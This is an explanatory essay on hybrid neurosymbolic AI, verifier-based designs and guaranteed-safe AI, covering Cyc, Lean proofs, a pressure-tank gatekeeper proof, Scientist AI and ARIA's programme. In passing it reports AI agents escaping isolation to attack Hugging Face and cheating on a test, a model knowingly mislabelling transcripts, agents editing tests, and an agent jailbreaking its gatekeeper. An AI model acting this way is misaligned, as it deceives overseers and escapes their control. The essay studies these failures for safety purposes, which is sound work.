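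Cyc's logic is sound, but most of its rules are only usually true. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, so errors can compound much as they do in LeCun's argument about LLMs. But many steps are certain (a daughter is always a child), which limits how much the errors compound.

Speed was another problem, because general reasoning is extremely slow in a language that can express nearly anything people say. Lenat's team handled this by writing more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one that balances chemical equations. They kept a general theorem prover as a last resort, but switched it off after noticing that it had run out of time on over a million queries in a row. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

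Cyc did some useful work in a project with the Cleveland Clinic. It took statistical links between mutations and diseases and looked for a chain of causes that could explain each one. A chain might imply, for example, that a patient would also have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in the records.

But Cyc never became the general system Lenat had promised. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes Yuxi Liu's essay on the project's history. In 1984 Lenat predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would start to learn by reading and running its own experiments. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use. Liu, in *Cyc*, writes that the project produced 30 million rules with $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, and finds no evidence of general intelligence.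 He also blames the company's secrecy. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, is kinder and calls Cyc neither a success nor a failure, though he agrees that keeping it proprietary was a big problem for researchers.

Cyc's worst bottleneck was probably getting information in. It could draw subtle conclusions about who knew what in *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after people had translated the plot into logic by hand. Lenat and Marcus suggested using LLMs as translators, since they can read ordinary text. When someone asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, its translation said that the date touched the object. Newer models would presumably do better, but a mistranslation is dangerous in this design because the reasoner will apply valid logic to the wrong statement.

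### Let the model guess and a program check

A less ambitious design has had more success. In it, the language model proposes an answer and a verifier, a program that checks the answer against precise rules, accepts or rejects it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a version for planning:

1. A user states the problem, and the language model helps fill in missing details.
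2. The model writes a candidate plan and puts it into a format that the checkers can read.
3. "Hard" checkers test whether the plan is possible, on time and within budget. "Soft" checkers, which may themselves be language models, comment on style and preferences.
4. If a hard checker objects, a controller sends the objection back to the model, which tries again.
5. The system releases a plan only when every hard checker accepts it.

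Suppose a bakery has to get a wedding cake and some flowers to a hotel by noon. At 10:00 the van and the cake are at the bakery, and the flowers are at a market that closes at 11:00. Driving takes 20 minutes between the bakery and the market, 30 between the market and the hotel, and 25 between the bakery and the hotel. Each stop to load or unload takes ten minutes. Someone has entered all this into the verifier, along with basic rules, such as that the van can unload only what is in it.

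| Model's plan | Verifier's response |
|---|---|
| Take the cake to the hotel, then go to the market for the flowers | Rejected: the van reaches the market at 11:15, after it closes |
| Go to the market for the flowers, drive to the hotel, unload flowers and cake | Rejected: the cake is not in the van |
| Load the cake, go to the market for the flowers, drive to the hotel, unload both | Accepted: finished at 11:20 |

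The verifier has caught two real mistakes, but the accepted plan leaves the cake for an hour in a van with no cooling on a hot August day, and the buttercream melts. It would have been better to fetch the flowers first, return for the cake and reach the hotel at 11:25, with the cake in the van for only 25 minutes. The verifier would have accepted that plan too, but it had no rule that favored it, because nobody had written down that buttercream melts.

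The bakery can add a rule about heat, but that rule won't stop someone from standing a bucket of flowers on the cake. A language model would very likely mention both problems if asked, so a soft checker might catch them, but without a guarantee. A symbolic checker's guarantee covers only what people have written down, and Lenat's project was more or less an attempt to write down everything that can go wrong, in any situation.

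### What a good verifier buys

A user can rely on a model that is usually wrong if the model can retry and an exact verifier checks each proposal. If each proposal has an independent 10% chance of being right, 22 attempts give the model a 90% chance of finding a right answer, and the verifier rejects every wrong one.

A leaky verifier is much less useful. If a share *p* of proposals are right and the verifier accepts all of those, but also accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

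(1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* at 10%, if a verifier passes one in 20 wrong answers, 31% of the answers it accepts are wrong. If it passes one in 1,000, the share falls to 0.9%. Allowing more attempts doesn't lower this share, because the system stops at the first answer the verifier accepts.

This is why it matters what checks the answers. In one experiment that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

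On Blocks World, a set of puzzles about restacking blocks, GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the problems. When an outside verifier checked its plans and sent back the errors, it solved 82% within 15 rounds. On a version with disguised names for the objects and actions, it solved only about 10%, even with the verifier. Every plan the system released was still correct, but the model rarely proposed one the verifier could accept. These figures come from models of 2023 and 2024, so they are poor evidence for the paper's general claim that LLMs can't plan, but they do show that a verifier can't make up for a model that rarely proposes a correct plan.

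### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics suits this design better than any other subject. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) pairs a language model with a program that derives everything that follows from a diagram. When the program can't finish a proof, the model adds a point or line to the diagram, and the program continues. On a set of 30 olympiad problems, the program alone solved 14 and the combination solved 25.

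DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and an improved version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People had first translated the problems into formal language.

By 2026 language models were producing research with proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an early version of Astra on problems that had been open for at least a decade. According to Quartz (2026), the Lean files never use "sorry", which marks an unproved step. Willison noted that OpenAI didn't reveal how many problems the model had failed to solve. Many failures would make the model less impressive, but they wouldn't affect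 whether the ten proofs are correct.

Without such a certificate, somebody has to read the proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the results it had not formalised could contain errors. Mathematicians can build on the formalised results fairly soon, but referees may need a long time to check the rest.

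Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but experts still have to check that the statement means what the mathematicians intended, as Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* points out. For example, if someone declares 3 and 5 as natural numbers in Lean, then 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem that involves subtraction can therefore have a valid proof but differ from the one the mathematicians meant to prove. Still, checking one statement is much less work than checking a 50-page proof.

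Coding agents rely on a weaker kind of verifier, a program's tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought of. A sorting program can pass its tests on ten lists and crash on an empty one. An agent may also cheat by editing the tests.

### Has Marcus been proved right?

Marcus thinks so. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he says that advance is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After its source code leaked, he pointed to a 3,167-line file that handles pattern matching with a long series of if-then conditions, with 486 branch points. He compared this with the work of the founders of symbolic AI and concluded that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling. He counts AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry and the tools that let chatbots run code as further examples. But he says that only the first of his four steps has been achieved.

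He has a good case against the people who dismissed hybrids altogether. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once compared working on hybrids to using petrol engines in the age of electric cars. Companies now routinely connect their models to ordinary software, and the models perform better as a result.

The claim about Claude Code is weaker, because nearly all software contains if-then conditions. If a long list of them makes a product neurosymbolic, almost any product that uses a language model qualifies. A commenter in the forum thread *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* made this objection to Marcus's earlier essay, joking that if a Python interpreter counts as a win, AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. Even Kambhampati and colleagues, who favour hybrids, complain that systems which merely use an LLM to translate problems for a solver are undeservedly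 called "neuro-symbolic". Claude Code's conditions don't amount to the rich knowledge and cognitive models that Marcus asked for in 2020.

The surrounding program also probably doesn't account for most of the improvement. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates the turning point for AI programming to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Code had already been available for months, and the better model made the difference, though Fowler credits the two together. The ARC-AGI-3 results also suggest that better models contributed more. A different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, but newer models had already raised the best score under the standard harness by much more.

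The defenders' best example is mathematics. In 2025, a year after DeepMind's hybrid won silver, OpenAI and DeepMind both reported gold-level olympiad scores from models that wrote their proofs in plain language, without Lean. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem, which Scientific American presented as progress on hallucination. According to OpenAI's account of the August results, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then put them into Lean. Lean therefore checked the finished work instead of guiding the search.

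The symbolic part is still useful. People had to grade the plain-language proofs, and a subtle error in one can look like a valid step. Developers also use automatic checkers in training, so a model that works in plain language may have gained some of its skill from them. But Marcus had argued that neural networks would reason badly without symbolic machinery at hand, and these results are evidence against his claim.

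### The bitter lesson

Some researchers expect general methods to outperform hand-built structure in the long run. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued this in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He cited 70 years of AI research, in which people kept building their own knowledge into systems for chess, Go, speech and vision, and "general methods that leverage computation" repeatedly outperformed those systems.

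Marcus answered in 2020 that Sutton had taken his examples from closed domains. Go has fixed rules, while common sense has to cope with anything, including one-off problems like improvising an air filter for the Apollo 13 astronauts. This was a reasonable distinction, but later developments have supported Sutton more than Marcus. Cyc's developers spent four decades encoding common sense, yet LLMs trained on ordinary text can now discuss far more of it than Cyc could. LLMs also make mistakes that Cyc would not, so Marcus can still argue that covering more topics doesn't make them reliable.

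The lesson is less of a threat to verifiers. Sutton counted both search and learning as general methods, and a system that proposes and checks answers is doing a kind of search. Lean's rules define what counts as a proof, not how to find one, so they don't limit a better model. With more computing power, the model can make more attempts. Of Marcus's four requirements, rich prior knowledge is the most vulnerable to Sutton's argument, at least if people have to write it by hand.

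### Where checking is cheap and exact

A verifier needs a definition of a right answer that a program can apply, and access to every fact the definition mentions. Formal mathematics, arithmetic, most puzzles and timetables with fixed rules meet both conditions. Software also meets them if someone has written down exactly what it should do. In these fields, checking an answer is also usually far easier than finding one. Confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication, but finding those factors from 8,633 may require trying many divisors.

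Most everyday requests fail at least one of the conditions. A good letter of condolence has no definition that a program can apply. A medical diagnosis has a clear right answer, but confirming it may take a biopsy. When a chatbot scales a cake recipe down from six people to four, a program can check that every quantity is two-thirds of the original, but not whether the smaller cake will burn if baked for the original time.

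Many requests combine requirements that a program can check with others that it can't. Someone who asks an agent to book a nice hotel near a conference for under €200 has given it a price limit, a location and presumably dates, all of which a program can check before the agent pays. Whether the hotel is nice is left to the model. Developers could probably do much more of this partial checking than they do now, and it would prevent some of the most expensive mistakes.

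## Could an AI system be built with guarantees about its conduct?

An AI that gives only correct answers can still do harm. It might give accurate advice to a poisoner, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could produce the right flags before they broke in. A guarantee about conduct therefore has to cover what happens in the world after the system acts.

Engineers give guarantees of this kind for bridges. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They want a similar guarantee for AI, with a stated upper limit on the probability of harm and reasoning behind it that outsiders can check. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, and Yann LeCun have each proposed a different design.

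### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The approach proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right.

This design adds a world model to the verifiers that check proofs, plans and code. Without a world model, a verifier can check that a valve setting is between 0 and 100, but not whether it will burst a tank.

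The paper ranks the options for each component. World models range from none, through black-box simulators learned from data, to models audited by experts or proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Most current testing of language models belongs near the bottom of these scales, and the paper counts only the upper levels as guarantees.

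The AI can be a network that nobody understands, because the verifier checks only what it does. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that checking behavior may be easier than making the AI's reasoning readable. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

People are harder to model than chess. The paper proposes listing everything a person might do, without predicting which they will do, and requiring the verifier to show that the system is safe in every case. A self-driving car would then have to be safe whether or not a pedestrian steps into the road. The longer the list, the more cautious the car has to be, and a car that allowed for every possible movement might never set off.

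### A tank that must stay at or below 10 bar

A small example shows what such a proof covers. Suppose an AI controls the gas in a tank whose pressure must never exceed 10 bar. Every second, the AI looks at a gauge and proposes to change the pressure by *u* bar over the next second. A short checking program stands between the AI and the valves, and its world model is

next pressure = present pressure + *u* + disturbance

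The gauge is accurate to within 0.1 bar, and disturbances, such as sunshine on the tank, add at most 0.2 bar per second. When the gauge reads *m*, the checker allows the AI's proposal only if

*m* + 0.1 + *u* + 0.2 ≤ 10

Otherwise it opens a vent, which lowers the pressure by 0.5 bar per second before any disturbance. If the gauge reads 9.3, the AI may add up to 0.4 bar. If it reads 9.8, the AI has to lower the pressure by at least 0.1 bar.

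To prove this works, assume the pressure is at or below 10 bar now. If the checker allows the proposal, the true pressure is at most *m* + 0.1, so a second later it is at most *m* + 0.1 + *u* + 0.2, which the rule keeps at or below 10. If the checker opens the vent, the pressure falls by at least 0.3, to 9.7 or less. In both cases the pressure is still at or below 10 at the next reading, so the same argument applies to every second after that.

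The AI appears in this proof only as the source of *u*, so the tank is just as safe if the AI hallucinates, ignores its instructions or chooses *u* in order to burst the tank. No amount of testing could establish this, and the proof holds whether or not the AI can recognise a test.

But the proof relies on everything else working as described:

- The gauge might clog and stick at 8 bar. The AI could then add 0.5 bar every second with the checker's approval, and the pressure would pass 10 bar within five seconds.
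- The vent might rust shut, or a fire might add far more than 0.2 bar per second.
- The pressure might spike and fall again between two readings.
- Someone might tamper with the computer. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware.
- The gas might be poisonous. The specification mentions only the pressure, so the checker would protect the tank by venting the gas over the neighbours.

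The paper therefore recommends a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a simple backup system that can take over. Here, the monitor could be a second gauge. Two gauges that are each accurate to within 0.1 bar can't differ by more than 0.2 bar, so a larger gap means that at least one has failed and the vent should open. If each gauge fails on one day in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same day once in 100 million days on average. But the failures may not be independent, because the same residue can clog both gauges.

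A footnote in the paper gives a formula for the remaining risk. If the world model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a system that someone has proved safe relative to the model will stay safe for *n* steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is the formula that LeCun used against language models, applied to the safeguard. With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, it guarantees a 92% chance of safety for a day but practically nothing for a year. A 99.9% guarantee for a year needs an ε of about one in 30 billion, and confirming that by observation alone would take roughly 3,000 years of error-free operation. The real risk is probably much lower than the formula implies, since most errors in a model do no damage. But the strength of the guarantee still depends on an estimate of ε.

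### A predictor with no goals of its own

Controllers like this one are already routine in robots and drones. It is much harder to write a world model for an AI that might do almost anything, and Bengio wants an AI to supply that model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes the idea. They argue that current training can produce agents with dangerous goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

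Instead of predicting text, Scientist AI is supposed to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It would generate theories that could explain the evidence, then weigh the predictions of all of them instead of relying on the best one:

*P*(harm if we act) = Σ *P*(theory, given the evidence) × *P*(harm if we act, given the theory)

Suppose the evidence makes it 98% likely that the residue in the tank is harmless and 2% likely that it reacts with heat. Heating the tank has a 0.01% chance of causing an explosion under the first theory and a 40% chance under the second, so the overall risk is about 0.8%. A system that considered only the likelier theory would put the risk at 0.01%, about 80 times too low.

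Scientists could use such a system for research. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the risk of each action a separate agent proposes. An ordinary program could then block any action whose estimated risk exceeds a set limit. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that building honesty into AI would make it safe, and that developers could do this largely by changing the training objective.

The sum is easy with two theories but usually impossible to compute exactly over every theory that fits the data. A neural network would have to approximate it, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations. They expect more computing power to make the estimates more accurate.

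A product built on a predictor without goals can still have goals. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, lists affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness among the requirements for agency. A harness (surrounding software) could supply both by repeatedly querying the predictor for the action that would make the most money and then carrying it out. Predictions can also affect the outcomes they predict. A forecast that a bank will fail may start a run on it, so a system that learned to prefer forecasts that come true would in effect be pursuing a goal.

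### Planning within limits

LeCun wants machines that act, but he wants them to plan differently. In what he calls objective-driven AI, one module estimates the present state of the world, and a world model predicts where each series of actions would lead. Another module scores each predicted outcome. Some scores measure progress on the task, and others act as guardrails. The system searches for the best-scoring plan that stays within the guardrails.

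A language model receives an instruction such as "keep the pressure below 10 bar" as text, and it may not comply. LeCun's planner would apply the limit in every calculation, whatever anyone typed. In theory, this answers Marcus's complaint that language models aren't bound by their instructions.

However, the limit applies to the pressure the model predicts. Suppose a planner considers a set of plans that would all take the tank to 10.3 bar, and it rejects any plan with a predicted pressure above 9.7 bar. If the prediction errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 bar, about one in 740 of these plans will wrongly pass. The chance that at least one passes is about 1% if the planner tries ten of them and 74% if it tries 1,000. If the dangerous plans also fill the tank faster, the planner will choose one that passes. A more powerful search can therefore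 make the system less safe unless the world model improves too.

A world model learned from video, as LeCun's would be, has no labels on its internal numbers. Developers would have to find the numbers that represent pressure, or a person standing nearby, before they could set limits on them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models on a scale, where this kind would probably count as a black-box simulator, one step above having no world model. A system that used it could plan very well without offering a guarantee about its conduct.

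### What the projects had built by late 2026

The largest public effort is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The aim was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would let other AI systems act only with mathematical guarantees. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams working on guarantees for safety-critical uses.

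Dalrymple then cancelled ARIA's £18 million competition to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he had thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan by the programme's new director, Ammann, moves the money to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. She also writes that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely.

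According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. These include efforts to contain AI agents and to protect the code on millions of Android devices. Under ARIA's call for proposals, a separate team will attack each verified system to look for weaknesses. The earlier projects are finishing, and one has built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients. The programme ends in 2027, and an AI gatekeeper for a power grid is still only an idea.

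The best demonstration of verified software predates the programme. Ammann cites a project by DARPA, the American defence research agency, that put formally verified components on real machines, including a helicopter with people aboard. The components withstood sustained attacks by experts. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a much smaller demonstration, in which his group extracted the method a neural network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it as a short program and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The same approach would have solved the problem Marcus found in 2001 with his network for copying binary numbers, though Tegmark acknowledges that addition is a toy example.

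LawZero's progress so far is mostly theoretical. Bengio launched it in June 2025 (Booth, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, 2025). LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical framework for training an honest predictor with no goals. Such a framework can show that safety follows from certain assumptions about training, but someone still has to show that a large network trained this way meets them.

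LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has much more money but is also at an early stage. It launched in January 2026, and Sacra's *AMI Labs* reports that it raised $1.03 billion in March. Sacra's *AMI's Research-First Slows Data* says the company still had no product that month. AMI Labs planned to adapt its world model to a customer's site, simulate possible actions and choose a safe one. LeCun and others have also released LeWorldModel, a research model with about 15 million parameters that learns from raw video images. French Tech Journal says LeWorldModel plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large general models. This is evidence that the method is efficient, but speed has little to do with whether the guardrails work.

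### When the world model is wrong

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach. Formal proofs need complete rules, and physics, chemistry and biology don't have them in a form that a prover could use. Even with complete rules, he says, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He is puzzled that leading researchers have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades.

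Biology is perhaps the clearest case. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one such proposal would require about a thousand years' worth of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't know what much of human genetic material does. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more modest version, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Someone can prove that a machine correctly checks orders against a list of forbidden sequences, but proving that it will never make anything dangerous would require knowing the effects of every possible sequence.

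Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. These are good replies. A regulator can question a written assumption about how often gauges stick, but can't easily question one that exists only in a model's training data. But people can only include the kinds of uncertainty they have thought of.

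They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing because an attacker needs to understand only the part of the world that one plan depends on, and can try again when something goes wrong, while a guarantee has to cover every plan.

In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of provable safety answered Dickson by arguing, as Melo and colleagues do, that people can design systems to be verifiable. He also expected AI to "open the floodgates" for safety applications once it could prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD, which he thought might happen by 2026. His forecast about theorems held up well, as OpenAI's models were producing machine-checked proofs of open problems that year. But better theorem provers don't provide better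 models of chemistry or crowds. ARIA said it moved its programme to cybersecurity because of urgency and the speed of AI progress, not because of Dickson's objection, but that is the field where his objection is weakest, because people wrote the rules that software follows.

### Why harm is hard to define

Even a perfect world model wouldn't show which outcomes are acceptable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, warned about this in 2014. He argued that a machine that optimises a few of the things people care about will often push the others to extremes, because its objective places no limits on them. The poisonous gas from the tank is a small example of this problem.

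Dalrymple and colleagues ask how anyone would specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could target something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints. But a system under strong pressure to reduce complaints may find ways to discourage people from complaining instead of giving better advice. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

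Developers could also have a machine learn what people want by watching them. But several sets of preferences can usually explain the same choices, even with unlimited data. A man who eats cake every day may like cake more than he values his health, or he may lack self-control and wish someone would stop him.

Russell favours leaving the machine unsure of the goal. He and his colleagues set this up as a game in which a person and a machine share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine then does best by asking questions and accepting correction. It still has to assume something about how people's behaviour reflects their wishes, so the problem of the man and the cake remains.

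For narrow tasks, people can often avoid defining harm. Nobody knows how to specify perfect object recognition, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can specify that a car as a whole must not hit anything.

### Do language models already understand what people want?

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made the problem much easier. His post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* cites two examples from Yudkowsky and Soares. In one, a man wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. In the other, Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room.

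Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could recognise these as bad outcomes, though he didn't claim that it cared about them, and that its moral judgement was approaching an average person's. He argued that Yudkowsky and Soares had expected it to be hard to write a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones, and that developers could soon get an adequate one by asking a language model.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thinks it is hard to put human values into an AI's preferences, but not into its predictions. Another critic compared Barnett's function to a program that phones a random stranger and asks what is good. That program is also short and gives access to human values, but nobody thinks it solves alignment. Someone objected that a stranger would lack a built-in model's context and speed.

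Barnett seems right about specification, because a language model would very likely have thought of the melting buttercream that the bakery's verifier missed. But the mislabelled transcripts support Yudkowsky's distinction, since Claude Mythos Preview knew the correct label and still gave the wrong one.

In a system with a separate gatekeeper, the AI agent no longer has to care about people's values, as long as the gatekeeper understands them and reports its judgement honestly. Barnett's function would be very useful for the gatekeeper's job, though it wouldn't give a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues rank an ordinary-language specification interpreted by a black-box AI below even a handwritten rule about a single hazard. The gatekeeper would also have to read whatever the agent wrote, so a persuasive agent could try to jailbreak it.

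Vojta Kovarik, commenting on Barnett's post, accepted that current models care about people's preferences. He thought the hard part had always been making powerful AI care robustly, even under strong pressure to achieve something else. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make language models impossible to jailbreak, without adding outside filters. Marcus similarly asks for dependable values.

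### Would these designs have prevented the attack on Hugging Face?

A verified gateway probably could have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face. It would have passed traffic only to a short list of approved addresses, and the agents had no legitimate reason to contact the site. As with the tank, their beliefs and motives wouldn't have mattered. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they found a way around the barrier. A machine-checked proof should close that kind of gap, and ARIA's eight projects might realistically produce such a gateway by 2027.

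A working Scientist AI might also have blocked the attack, by estimating that it was likely to harm someone. That would have helped even if nobody had thought of listing addresses, but the protection would only have been as good as the estimate. LeCun's planner would have needed a guardrail against entering other people's computers, defined using what its world model had learned about computers and owners.

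None of these barriers would have stopped the agents from cheating on the test itself.

The gateway also works best for an agent that doesn't need to contact outsiders. An agent that answers customers or negotiates with suppliers has to send them messages. A checker can prove that each message goes to a permitted address, but whether the message misleads its reader still depends on the model that wrote it.
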